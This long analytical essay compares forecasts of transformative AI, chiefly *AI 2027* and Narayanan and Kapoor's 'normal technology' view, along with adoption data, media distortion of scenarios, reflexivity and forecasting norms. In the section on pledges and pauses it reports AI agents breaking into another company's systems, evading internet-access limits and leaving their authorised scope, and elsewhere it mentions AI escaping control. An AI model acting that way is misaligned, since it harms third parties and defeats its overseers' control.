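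Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite lesson from self-driving cars. Waymo was careful and leads the market, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and closed. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They think carelessness helped cause these failures. This is a small sample, though, and officials in this industry could take away a company's licence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that firms often race to cut corners when the harm falls on other people, as the owners of steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants once did, and that only regulation ended these races. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, whereas in *AI 2027* the armed forces are one of the three most important adopters, along with politicians and the AI companies.

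AI companies are the hardest case for a theory of slow diffusion, because they face little regulation, know how to use AI and can put a new model to work the day it is ready. If AI speeds up their research until they have superintelligence, the decisive events will have happened before most hospitals and courts have adopted AI, and the 20-year sum above, though correct, would be irrelevant.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. But they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI systems start building better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement.

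In a May 2026 post, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can also do harm with AI before organisations across the economy adopt it. They favour resilience against misuse, which means spreading defences across society. They are wary of restricting what companies may release, because such restrictions burden people who did no harm and depend on a single chokepoint.

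Institutions that are slow to adopt AI may also be slow to adopt defences against it. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI for its billing may take as long to replace software that an attacker's AI can break into. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and partly blame "sclerosis" in the US federal government. If institutions change as slowly as they argue, there is reason to doubt that these defences will be ready in time.

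### What both camps signed

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the two sides. Narayanan and Kapoor signed it with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The statement grew out of a workshop that July, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

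In the statement, "strong AGI" means AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that people will move to other tasks as AI takes over some of theirs. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all.

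All five think AI might reach top scores on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. They want independent auditors to evaluate advanced systems, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They oppose letting current AI control critical systems, and they think a secret, rapid jump in capability would be dangerous.

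| What still divides them | Authors of *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| How strong AGI could come about | AI companies automate their own research, and progress accelerates dramatically | Only through feedback from the real world, which limits the pace |
| When | Medians of 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland) | Not soon, and people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
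| What benchmark scores show | Some are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | Little about how easily AI could do the job itself |
| Alignment, or training AI to act as people intend | Essential for strong AGI, because other controls will fail | Helpful, alongside other ways of controlling AI |

The signatories from both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Less than a year after they made that prediction, OpenAI's agents produced their Navier–Stokes proof. People had chosen the problem, so the prediction may still hold, but both camps seem to have expected less of AI than it has already done in mathematics.

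They also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. By November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues put the chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Faster progress on benchmarks would not require Narayanan and Kapoor to change their theory, but strong AGI coming out of a laboratory within a few years would.

### How many firms use AI, and what they get from it

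Forecasters can predict a technology accurately and still be wrong about its effects. In 2021 Kokotajlo published the forecast *What 2026 Looks Like*. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are unlikely to be biased in his favour, call his technical predictions "eerily accurate". They add that his predictions about society mostly got even the direction wrong, and that he conceded this in a discussion with one of them.

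AI adoption is easier to measure than most of AI's social effects. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the share of firms using it rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in March 2031. If it follows an S-curve, with the fastest growth in the middle, it will reach 50% in late 2029. Both dates are rough, because a rounding error of half a point would move them considerably. They are much later than they would be if AI transformed most workplaces by 2028, but much earlier than if AI spread as slowly as electricity did.

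Other surveys give very different figures. TechInformed reports on a note by Federal Reserve staff that compares three of them. About 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025. In November of that year, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked for firms that had adopted AI. All three figures can be true because the first counts firms and the other two count workers. If a town has nine shops with ten workers each and one factory with 910, and only the factory uses AI, then 10% of firms have adopted AI but 91% of workers work for a firm that has adopted it.

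Access to AI also differs from use. ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months are a common example of rapid adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that two months is long enough to try a chatbot but too short to reorganise any work around it. A year later, the number of users had apparently only doubled. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

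Newer surveys show the same gap. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey in which 86% of small businesses used AI in August 2026, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. All the businesses surveyed had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they may well be keener on AI than most. The New York Fed found that more than 60% of service firms in its region used AI in 2026, up from 40% a year earlier. But only a small share of each firm's workers tended to use it, according to Human Progress' *Regional Businesses Are Adopting AI Without Widespread Layoffs*.

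The reasons firms give for not adopting AI help test whether better AI would remove the barriers to adoption. In the New York Fed's survey, more than a third of non-adopters worried about privacy or security, about as many worried about accuracy, and roughly a third lacked staff with the right skills, while few mentioned cost. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that most non-adopters say AI doesn't apply to their operations. More capable systems would make fewer errors, need less skill to use and apply to more businesses, so Alexander and his colleagues have a point about most of these barriers. Better AI would do less to reassure firms worried about sharing customer data.

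So far, firms report few effects from AI. The US National Bureau of Economic Research published a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026) summarises. About 69% of the firms used AI, but more than 90% said it had not affected employment over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity. On average, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. American employees who answered the same question expected employment to rise by 0.5%. Since 60% of the firms expected no productivity gain, the other 40% must have expected an average gain of about 3.5%.

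Software should be among the first industries to change, since programmers adopted AI early and can distribute their products instantly. In September 2026, MIT Sloan described a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. These figures fit the theory of bottlenecks well, since people still have to decide what to build, review the code and find users. However, some of the extra activity may just be wordier code.

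These results provide little evidence about a takeoff inside an AI company, which requires faster research but no outside customers. Early evidence for such a takeoff was also weak. A post on Second Thoughts points out that when Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario's first year, they estimated AI's acceleration of AI research at only 17% of what they had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that nobody can observe this acceleration directly, and that the figure was so low mostly because they had revised their estimate of its April 2025 level.

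METR's report of November 2026 estimates that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. If that is right, research inside one company has sped up greatly while the share of American firms using AI has risen by a few percentage points. *AI 2027* predicts this kind of gap, but outsiders still can't check METR's estimate.

### Pledges, pauses and an accord

Forecasters also have to guess how AI companies and governments will react to danger. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, it dropped that pledge in February 2026 and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. We would expect this change if competition forces companies to move quickly. It also shows that forecasters can't rely much on pledges that companies are free to rewrite.

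OpenAI's behaviour later that year was harder to reconcile with a pure race. In July, AI agents it was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, the company announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

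Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that companies would find poorly controlled AI too error-prone to make business sense. The shelved release fits that prediction, but the break-in fits it less well. OpenAI became more cautious only after its agents had harmed another company, while its own customers were still unaffected. That is closer to the history of steamboats and mines, in which outsiders suffered the harm from accidents.

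The pauses may hardly change the date of any milestone. On METR's post-2024 trend, time horizons double every 89 days, so even a complete two-week stop would delay progress by less than a sixth of a doubling. A six-month stop would delay it by about two doublings, but only at the company that stopped. The date of the first superhuman AI researcher depends on the fastest company, so a pause by one firm matters much less if its rivals carry on.

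Governments could make all the AI companies stop, but the United States chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Nobody can enforce it in court. Both camps in the joint statement had called for independent audits, but they wanted transparency about safety measures to be compulsory.

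In *AI 2027*, the decision whether to keep racing or slow down comes in late 2027, after a whistleblower reveals evidence that the leading company can't trust its newest system. Officials then join the company's leaders on a committee that decides. In reality, a company paused on its own initiative more than a year earlier, after incidents that it investigated and disclosed. *AI 2027* seems to have underestimated how soon a company would restrain itself, at least for a while.

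The government's relations with the companies have also differed from the scenario. Alexander and colleagues report that the Defense Department signed large contracts with AI companies in 2025, while their scenario had put them in late 2026. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports that in 2026 Anthropic, one of the department's suppliers, sued it for designating the company a supply-chain risk.

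Readers can include such behaviour in a forecast by estimating how likely a slowdown is. The middle of the AI Futures Project's range for AI that surpasses top experts before 2028 is 50%. Suppose a reader takes that as the probability if nobody slows down much, gives a serious slowdown a 30% chance, and thinks it would cut the probability to 10%. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. OpenAI's pauses are a reason to give a slowdown a higher chance than in February, when Anthropic had just dropped its pledge. The accord adds little to that chance, because its signatories can still decide to race.

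## How scenarios reach the public, governments and markets

Most voters, ministers and investors never read the original forecast. They learn of it from a headline, a speech or a fall in share prices, and the people who pass it on may leave out its probability, its conditions or even the event it is about. Forecasters sometimes omit these details from their own titles and press releases.

### Two weeks in 2023

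On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories agreed on how much attention the risk deserves, but someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 50%.

The statement's organisers were the first to change its claim. The statement had listed AI risk alongside nuclear war as a priority, but the headline of Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) compared their size, putting AI risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The same day, Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported in the New York Times that "industry leaders" considered AI a risk "on a par" with pandemics and nuclear wars. More than 350 people had signed, including the heads of OpenAI,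 Google DeepMind and Anthropic. IT Brew (2023) noted that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had signed, but Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, had not.

On 12 June, Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, said that alarm about AI was "loudest from the developers who designed it". He said these scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity" comparable to nuclear war. Their actual claims were less definite, and he didn't mention the experts who disagreed with them. Oman Observer's *AI threat similar to nuclear war risk* (2023) presented the comparison as Guterres's own opinion.

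Guterres used the warning mainly as an introduction. He then said that generative AI must not distract people from the harm digital technology was already doing, and his proposals that day concerned hate speech and disinformation. Many researchers shared the worry. In the AI Impacts survey later that year, about half of the respondents gave extinction or a similarly severe outcome at least a 10% chance. He could have added one sentence saying that researchers were worried and that they disagreed.

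Governments also heard from critics. *Big bang, low bar* says the question of extinction reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. But the Los Angeles Times (2023) had asked in a headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy, and the editors of *Nature* wanted people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called the apocalyptic concerns exaggerated. Its committee didn't rule out a catastrophe, however.

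Three years later, headline writers were still making such claims more extreme. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon, and as warning that "most people could die". His words describe a catastrophe, but not the extinction in the headline. Under the definitions in the 2022 forecasting tournament, a disaster that killed most people would not count as extinction if 5,000 survived.

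### The title of AI 2027

*AI 2027* gave far more detail than the 2023 statement, including dates and probabilities. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported almost a million visitors to their website within weeks, and 166,000 views of one interview. Kokotajlo appeared on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* and on the show of the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. The careers charity 80,000 Hours retold the story in a video. JD Vance, the US vice-president, appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview in May 2025. Lifland told AXRP that the attention it received was at roughly the 90th percentile of his expectations.

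Much of the press took the title for a prediction. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project published a list of errors in the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror, the Washington Post and the business magazine Inc. The Inc article, which a blog reposted as *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), differs from the scenario in almost every respect that matters:

| | In the scenario | In the article |
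|---|---|---|
| What it is | One possible future, set in the authors' most likely year | A prediction by Kokotajlo |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | By April 2027 |
| Human extinction | 2030, in one of two endings | April 2027 |

Lifland told AXRP that he put the chance of human extinction after an AI takeover at less than 50%, and that many of his co-authors had been close to 50%.

Several newspapers also reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast, but they wrongly compared his old mode, 2027, with a new median or a model's output with median inputs. Readers of Inc's report that he now expected superintelligence in 2034 would have concluded that he had been wrong by seven years. His median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. Some journalists also attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo because the group's website showed Lifland's by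 default. A note beside the graphs explained this, and the group has since made Kokotajlo's numbers the default.

AI 2027 disclosed the difference between mode and median in its first footnote. In his launch post for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether the authors really expected events to move so fast. He said they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because it "would be annoying to change". Rewriting a long story would have taken weeks. Still, a reader who sees a year in a title will reasonably assume that the authors expect the event then.

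Lifland accepts that the title contributed to the misunderstanding. He thinks it also did some good, because many people came to believe that AGI could arrive soon, which was the group's message. He was more disappointed that so few people wrote good alternative scenarios. Much of the best criticism concerned the timelines model, which had taken about 5% as much effort as the story. Some readers were surprised to hear that the story hadn't come from the model. Kokotajlo replied that the group had worked on both in parallel, mostly using the model as a check, and would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

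In November 2026 the group again chose a title that states its forecast without the conditions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists the group's latest timelines update in its references, under a title that ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down much, and it relies heavily on one estimate from METR that outsiders can't check. If newspapers leave out those conditions this time, they will be following the group's own title.

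### Why detail persuades

Adding a detail never makes a story more likely, since P(A and B) can't exceed P(A). People often think it does, a mistake that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy.

In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations, and gave an average of 0.47%. An invasion followed by a suspension is only one way a suspension could happen, so it can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason, yet its average estimate was more than three times as high. Each person saw only one version, so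 they can't have taken the first question to mean a suspension without an invasion.

In a 1982 study by Tversky and Kahneman, forecasters rated a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet relations as more likely than a break alone, because the invasion supplied a reason for the break. A writer who explains how AI escapes control, down to the memo that a whistleblower leaks, similarly gives readers a reason to expect extinction. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave perhaps a 10–20% chance to the AI having the particular goals it has in the scenario. By that estimate, the full story is at most 20% likely, before counting any other detail.

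But the experiment doesn't show which group was wrong. The analysts who saw only the suspension may have underestimated its probability because they couldn't think of a cause. If so, the story improved the other group's judgement.

Lifland also argued that a careful scenario can include too few extraordinary events. If each month has a 3% chance of such an event, an author who always picks the most likely development will never include one, even though the chance of at least one in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few wild events for this reason. He added that critics would have rightly attacked any particular one as implausible.

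Vivid stories also affect which risks people discuss. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the stories in books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom make AGI very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

### A memo from June 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, a small investment research firm published a scenario about the economy. Citrini and Shah (2026), in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, wrote it as a memo from June 2028, looking back on a crash that AI had caused by working too well. Its chain of events runs as follows:

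1. Companies replace white-collar workers with AI agents.
2. Those workers spend less.
3. Companies that sell to them lose revenue, and cut costs by buying more AI.
4. Borrowers default on private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks, and the losses spread to insurers.
5. The S&P 500 index of large American companies stands 38% below its peak, and unemployment reaches 10.2%, slightly above its worst level after the 2008 financial crisis.

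The preface to Citrini and Shah's scenario, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". Citrini and Shah wanted to explore a neglected possibility and prepare readers for "left tail risks", meaning unlikely but very bad outcomes, though they didn't say how unlikely this one was. They end by returning the reader to February 2026, when there is still time to prepare.

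Linas writes in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that 16 million people read the essay on X, but X counts views, and many viewers will have scrolled past. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, shared it with the comment "And you think I'm bearish." IBM's shares fell nearly 13%, and shares in the investment firm KKR fell 9%.

Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the dip "may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The words "may" and "partly" are both necessary, because the essay came out on a Sunday and traders on Monday morning were reacting to it and to everything else that had happened since Friday. IBM is a poor example of the essay's influence, because Anthropic was promoting Claude that same Monday as a tool for modernising programs in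 COBOL, an old language that many of IBM's customers depend on. KKR is a better example, because it has large private credit and insurance businesses, which are the fourth link in the chain. But shares in such firms can fall for many reasons, and nobody can tell from a share price how much the essay contributed.

Even if the essay did cause share prices to fall, investors may not have mistaken it for a forecast. Suppose it persuaded them that the chance of a 38% crash was 3% instead of 1%. Their expected loss would rise by 2% of 38%, or about 0.8%, so a market fall of that size would be a sensible response to a scenario they still thought very unlikely. A 13% fall in one company's shares would require a much larger change in their beliefs.

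Economists disputed the scenario's chain of events. Fortune (2026) describes a rebuttal by Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a firm that makes markets in shares and bonds. Flight used current economic data, pointing out that companies were advertising more jobs for software engineers. That shows the crisis hadn't begun, but doesn't rule out one in 2028. His argument about costs also applies to later years. He argued that if companies tried to automate office work all at once, the price of computing would rise until some workers were cheaper than the AI.

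Linas thought the essay deserved its audience but objected to how fast its scenario unfolds. He estimated that the economy would have to change 10 to 12 times as fast as it ever has, and that everything that normally limits a recession would have to fail at once.

The second link is less certain than it looks, because others may spend the money that a company saves on wages. Suppose a worker earns $100,000 and spends $90,000 of it, and her employer saves $80,000 by replacing her with AI that costs $20,000. If the employer keeps the savings as profit, shareholders spend a quarter of that profit, and the AI supplier spends everything it receives, total spending falls from $90,000 to $40,000. If competition instead forces the employer to cut its prices by $80,000, customers can spend that money elsewhere, and total spending may hardly change.

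The spiral may also stop by itself. If the first layoffs reduce spending by $100 billion, and every lost dollar leads companies to cut another 60 cents, the total loss is $100 billion/(1 − 0.6), or $250 billion, which would be a serious but limited recession. The loss grows without limit only if each lost dollar causes at least another dollar of cuts and the government and central bank do nothing. Citrini and Shah could answer that a tail risk is by definition a case in which the usual limits fail. So far, most firms that use AI report no effect on employment.

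### An intelligence explosion, with error bars

A warning in September 2026 had much stronger scientific backing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) considered whether AI that does AI research could compress years of progress into months. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

Readers had already seen the phrase "intelligence explosion" in August, when Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that the "opening stages" of one might have arrived if the leaders of AI companies were right. When the paper appeared, some outlets reported that AI was nearing the turning point and others that an explosion was far from certain. The Brazilian magazine Exame warned in its headline that the pace of AI could become uncontrollable in the coming years.

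A journalist could support any of these versions from the paper. Chan and colleagues write that AI hasn't yet raised productivity enough to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are "likely approaching that threshold". They also describe the evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. Most of the coverage turned on which of those sentences a reporter chose, whereas the paper examines each possible brake separately:

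| What might prevent an explosion | The evidence, according to Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Discoveries become harder to make | Limited data suggest that this wouldn't be enough |
| Experiments need more computing power | Mixed |
| Training data run out | Varies by field, and is less of a problem for AI research than for biology |
| AI can't do some of the work | Only indirect evidence that this can be overcome |
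| Training a model takes months | No direct evidence |

The first row depends on r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement in AI adds more research capacity than the next one needs, and slows if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues use published estimates for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals for two of the areas extend below 1.

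They then calculate how fast an explosion could be. Averaging the three areas, each doubling in the quality of AI software takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

and progress is then more than ten times as fast as it is today. This assumes that AI already does all the research, that r stays the same and that computing power and data never run short. If r were 0.73, near the bottom of one of the intervals, and discoveries became harder at the same rate, the nine doublings would take more than eight years and progress would keep slowing down. A newspaper that printed either figure alone would mislead its readers, since the data allow both.

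The paper also gives mid-2028 as the date for automating AI research projects that take months. Chan and colleagues call this a tentative extrapolation, and explain in an endnote that it extends the trend in METR's time horizons. The date is cautious compared with METR's trend since 2024, which would reach a four-month task by about September 2027. It still has the weaknesses of extending that trend far beyond the tasks METR has tested.

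The paper's policy proposal depends less on the date. Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports on how much AI research is done by AI, partly because only the companies have the data that would settle the question. A reader who finds the explosion improbable could still support this requirement.

### What frightening stories do to opinion

The *Nature* editorial reflects a common fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw five news items about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. The items came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New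 York Times so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups.

The items about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms:

| Effect of existential-risk items on views of immediate harms | Change | Adjusted p-value |
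|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, first experiment (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| The same, third experiment (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| How serious they would be, second experiment (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same, third experiment (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce three or four false positives. Only the third row shows any sign of distraction, and that effect disappeared when they repeated the test with more people. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

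These experiments are good evidence against a simple form of the distraction argument, in which people who start worrying about extinction stop worrying about bias. They are weaker evidence about parliaments and newspapers. A participant can rate both risks highly, but the time a committee spends on extinction leaves less for deepfakes. The experiments also measured opinions after participants had read five short items once, whereas the public has heard about extinction for years.

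Campaigners worry instead that the stories don't persuade the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp and can't see themselves in the story. Their message tests with 1,063 people supported talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Several members of the team work for organisations that run or advise campaigns, so they were looking for messages that move people. A message can do that without being accurate, and the size of the extinction risk doesn't depend on how well warnings about it persuade people.

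### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a prediction of an eclipse, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts, because it can influence the companies, investors and governments that decide what happens next. This effect is called reflexivity.

Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that helped to make itself true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Chipmakers came to treat the trend as a timetable. A company that expected its rivals to double on schedule had to do the same, and its suppliers prepared the equipment in time for the next generation. This shared expectation couldn't sustain the trend indefinitely, and chipmakers fell behind schedule as components approached the size of a few dozen atoms.

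Forecasts of AGI may help bring it about, because investors who believe them fund data centres that developers use to train better systems. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies are investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Nobody knows how much of that investment is due to the forecasts rather than to revenue from existing products.

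A forecaster can in principle allow for her forecast's effect on the outcome. Suppose a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody publishes a forecast, but publishing a probability f attracts enough investment to raise that chance to 0.2 + 0.5f. If she publishes 20%, the chance becomes 30% and her forecast is too low. Only a forecast of 40% is accurate, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

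Warnings can have the opposite effect, making the events they predict less likely. Suppose a disaster has a 45% chance if nobody mentions it, and publishing a forecast of f reduces this to 0.45 − 0.5f because governments respond. A forecaster who honestly publishes 45% lowers the chance to 22.5%. Over many such warnings, she will look like an alarmist because disasters happen half as often as she forecast. The accurate figure to publish is 30%, because the chance after publication is then also 30%. In practice, nobody knows the size of these effects, or even their direction. When Citrini and Shah described AI succeeding beyond expectations, some investors responded by selling shares.

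Forecasts that influence events are also harder to check. The AI Futures Project partly avoids this problem by assuming no deliberate slowdown, which separates what the technology allows from how people react to the forecast. But if a government halts development in 2027 because of the forecast, no superhuman AI researcher will appear that year, and nobody will be able to tell from the outcome whether one would have appeared without the halt.

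## What forecasting communities accept as evidence

If a forecast can change its own outcome, or won't resolve for decades, readers have to judge it by how the forecaster reached it. Most forecasters of transformative AI publish on blogs, forums and forecasting platforms, where the standards of evidence differ from those of academic journals.

Many people who publish forecasts of transformative AI belong to one of three overlapping communities. Rationalists, who gather on the forum LessWrong, try to reason better by putting probabilities on their beliefs. Effective altruists look for ways to do the most good with limited money and time, and many have concluded that reducing the risks of AI is one such way. Forecasters on platforms such as Metaculus compete to make accurate predictions on topics from elections to epidemics.

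### The working rules

Members of these communities expect one another to state credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers. Forecasters lose some credibility when they gave a low credence to what happened. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2033, another gives 10%, and AGI doesn't arrive by then. The first gave a 40% chance to what happened and the second gave 90%, so a reader who had trusted them equally should now favour the second's forecast by odds of 2.25 to one. Critics complain that credences give forecasters an excuse, because the first can still say that 60% was right. They are right that this is a weak check. An election forecaster can compare her model with the votes in every district the next morning, whereas a forecaster of AGI gets one result, years later.

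Forecasters also explain their reasoning, and modellers often publish their code, which allowed titotal to find faults in the AI 2027 model. Some forecasters offer bets because they believe people think harder when they can lose money. A bet on extinction needs an unusual arrangement, because nobody can collect afterwards. A sceptic might pay $100 now to a woman who fears extinction within ten years, and she would owe him $200 if they are both still alive at the end of that time. But this is equivalent to a loan at about 7% interest, so she may accept only because she wants to borrow money. Prediction markets have a similar problem with distant questions, since traders must tie up their money for years. Sarma and colleagues add that few people trade on these questions, so a rich trader with a stake in AI could move the price to promote a story that suits her.

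Each of these habits resembles something scientists do:

| Community practice | Closest scientific practice | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A dated probability with written resolution criteria | Preregistration: recording the hypothesis and the planned analysis before seeing the data | Forecasters record their answer, but seldom how they will interpret a surprise |
| Published code and inputs | Replication: repeating a study with new data | Readers who rerun a model check its code but not its assumptions |
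| Comments from anyone after publication | Peer review: an editor asks experts, usually anonymous, to assess a paper before publication | Nobody has to read the work, and the author decides which criticisms to accept |
| Bets and forecasting prizes | None in common use | Forecasters lose money or rank when they are wrong |

### Does a forecast need peer review?

Some effective altruists think these rules let people present guesses and stories as data. One critic compares the AI 2027 model with the budgets that politicians draw up for a new railway in his city. Supporters assume many drivers will switch to the train, opponents assume few will, and residents who know nothing about traffic modelling can't tell who is right. He advises people to distrust any new model until outside researchers accept it. He also objects to using evidence about one thing as evidence about another, such as treating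 METR's results on software tasks as a sign that AI will soon do every kind of work.

Defenders reply that nobody has given a neutral test for what counts as evidence. They argue that peer review has little evidence behind it either, since many reviewed findings failed when other teams repeated the studies. They add that medical researchers learn from mice even though mice differ from patients. On this view, METR's trend is evidence about AGI, though weak.

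The critic agreed with much of this. He has reviewed papers for conferences and thinks the process mainly removes the worst ones. He cites unreviewed papers himself, and holds that the real test of a study is what other researchers make of it afterwards. The AI 2027 model faced that test and did poorly, since its makers corrected it repeatedly and replaced it before the end of the year. Nor have independent researchers adopted the model and built on it, which his test also requires. Sarma and colleagues note that a single team or person usually produces the influential models, and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce them.

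The economist Tyler Cowen called titotal's critique of the AI 2027 scenario excellent and argued that the scenario should have been submitted to a journal. One blogger found this baffling, because the critique had appeared without a journal's help. A reader replied that an editor would have obtained such a review before publication, from experts the authors had not chosen, and could have held the paper back until they dealt with it. Instead, titotal volunteered his critique, the authors chose which of his points to accept, and most people who saw the scenario probably never saw the critique.

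Journals are slow, however. Karger and colleagues' paper on the 2022 forecasting tournament appeared in a journal in 2025. Grace and colleagues' paper on their 2023 survey followed that October, when AI Impacts had already collected the answers to its next survey. A two-year review of the AI 2027 model would have lasted until 2027. But Karger's and Grace's teams both released their results long before the journals did, so forecasters can publish at once and still submit to a journal. Reviewers of the AI 2027 model would probably have asked why each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. They might well have missed the bug in the code, because many reviewers never run the code. A group in a hurry could pay two hostile experts to examine its model before the launch and publish their reports with it.

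### Why science leaves evidence out

In a 2026 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR explains why both sides have a point. She compares science with a court. A judge excludes rumours about where the defendant was that night, and jurors are not supposed to convict a man because he looks shifty, though either could reasonably shift someone's opinion a little. Scientists also exclude arguments and hunches that may be informative, so they reach the truth later than a perfect reasoner would, and later than some individuals do. In 1896, the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much the planet would warm because of carbon dioxide from human activity. By Cotra's rough count, scientists took another eighty years to reach a consensus.

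In return, people who start from different opinions can agree. Bayes' rule shows why this takes strong evidence:

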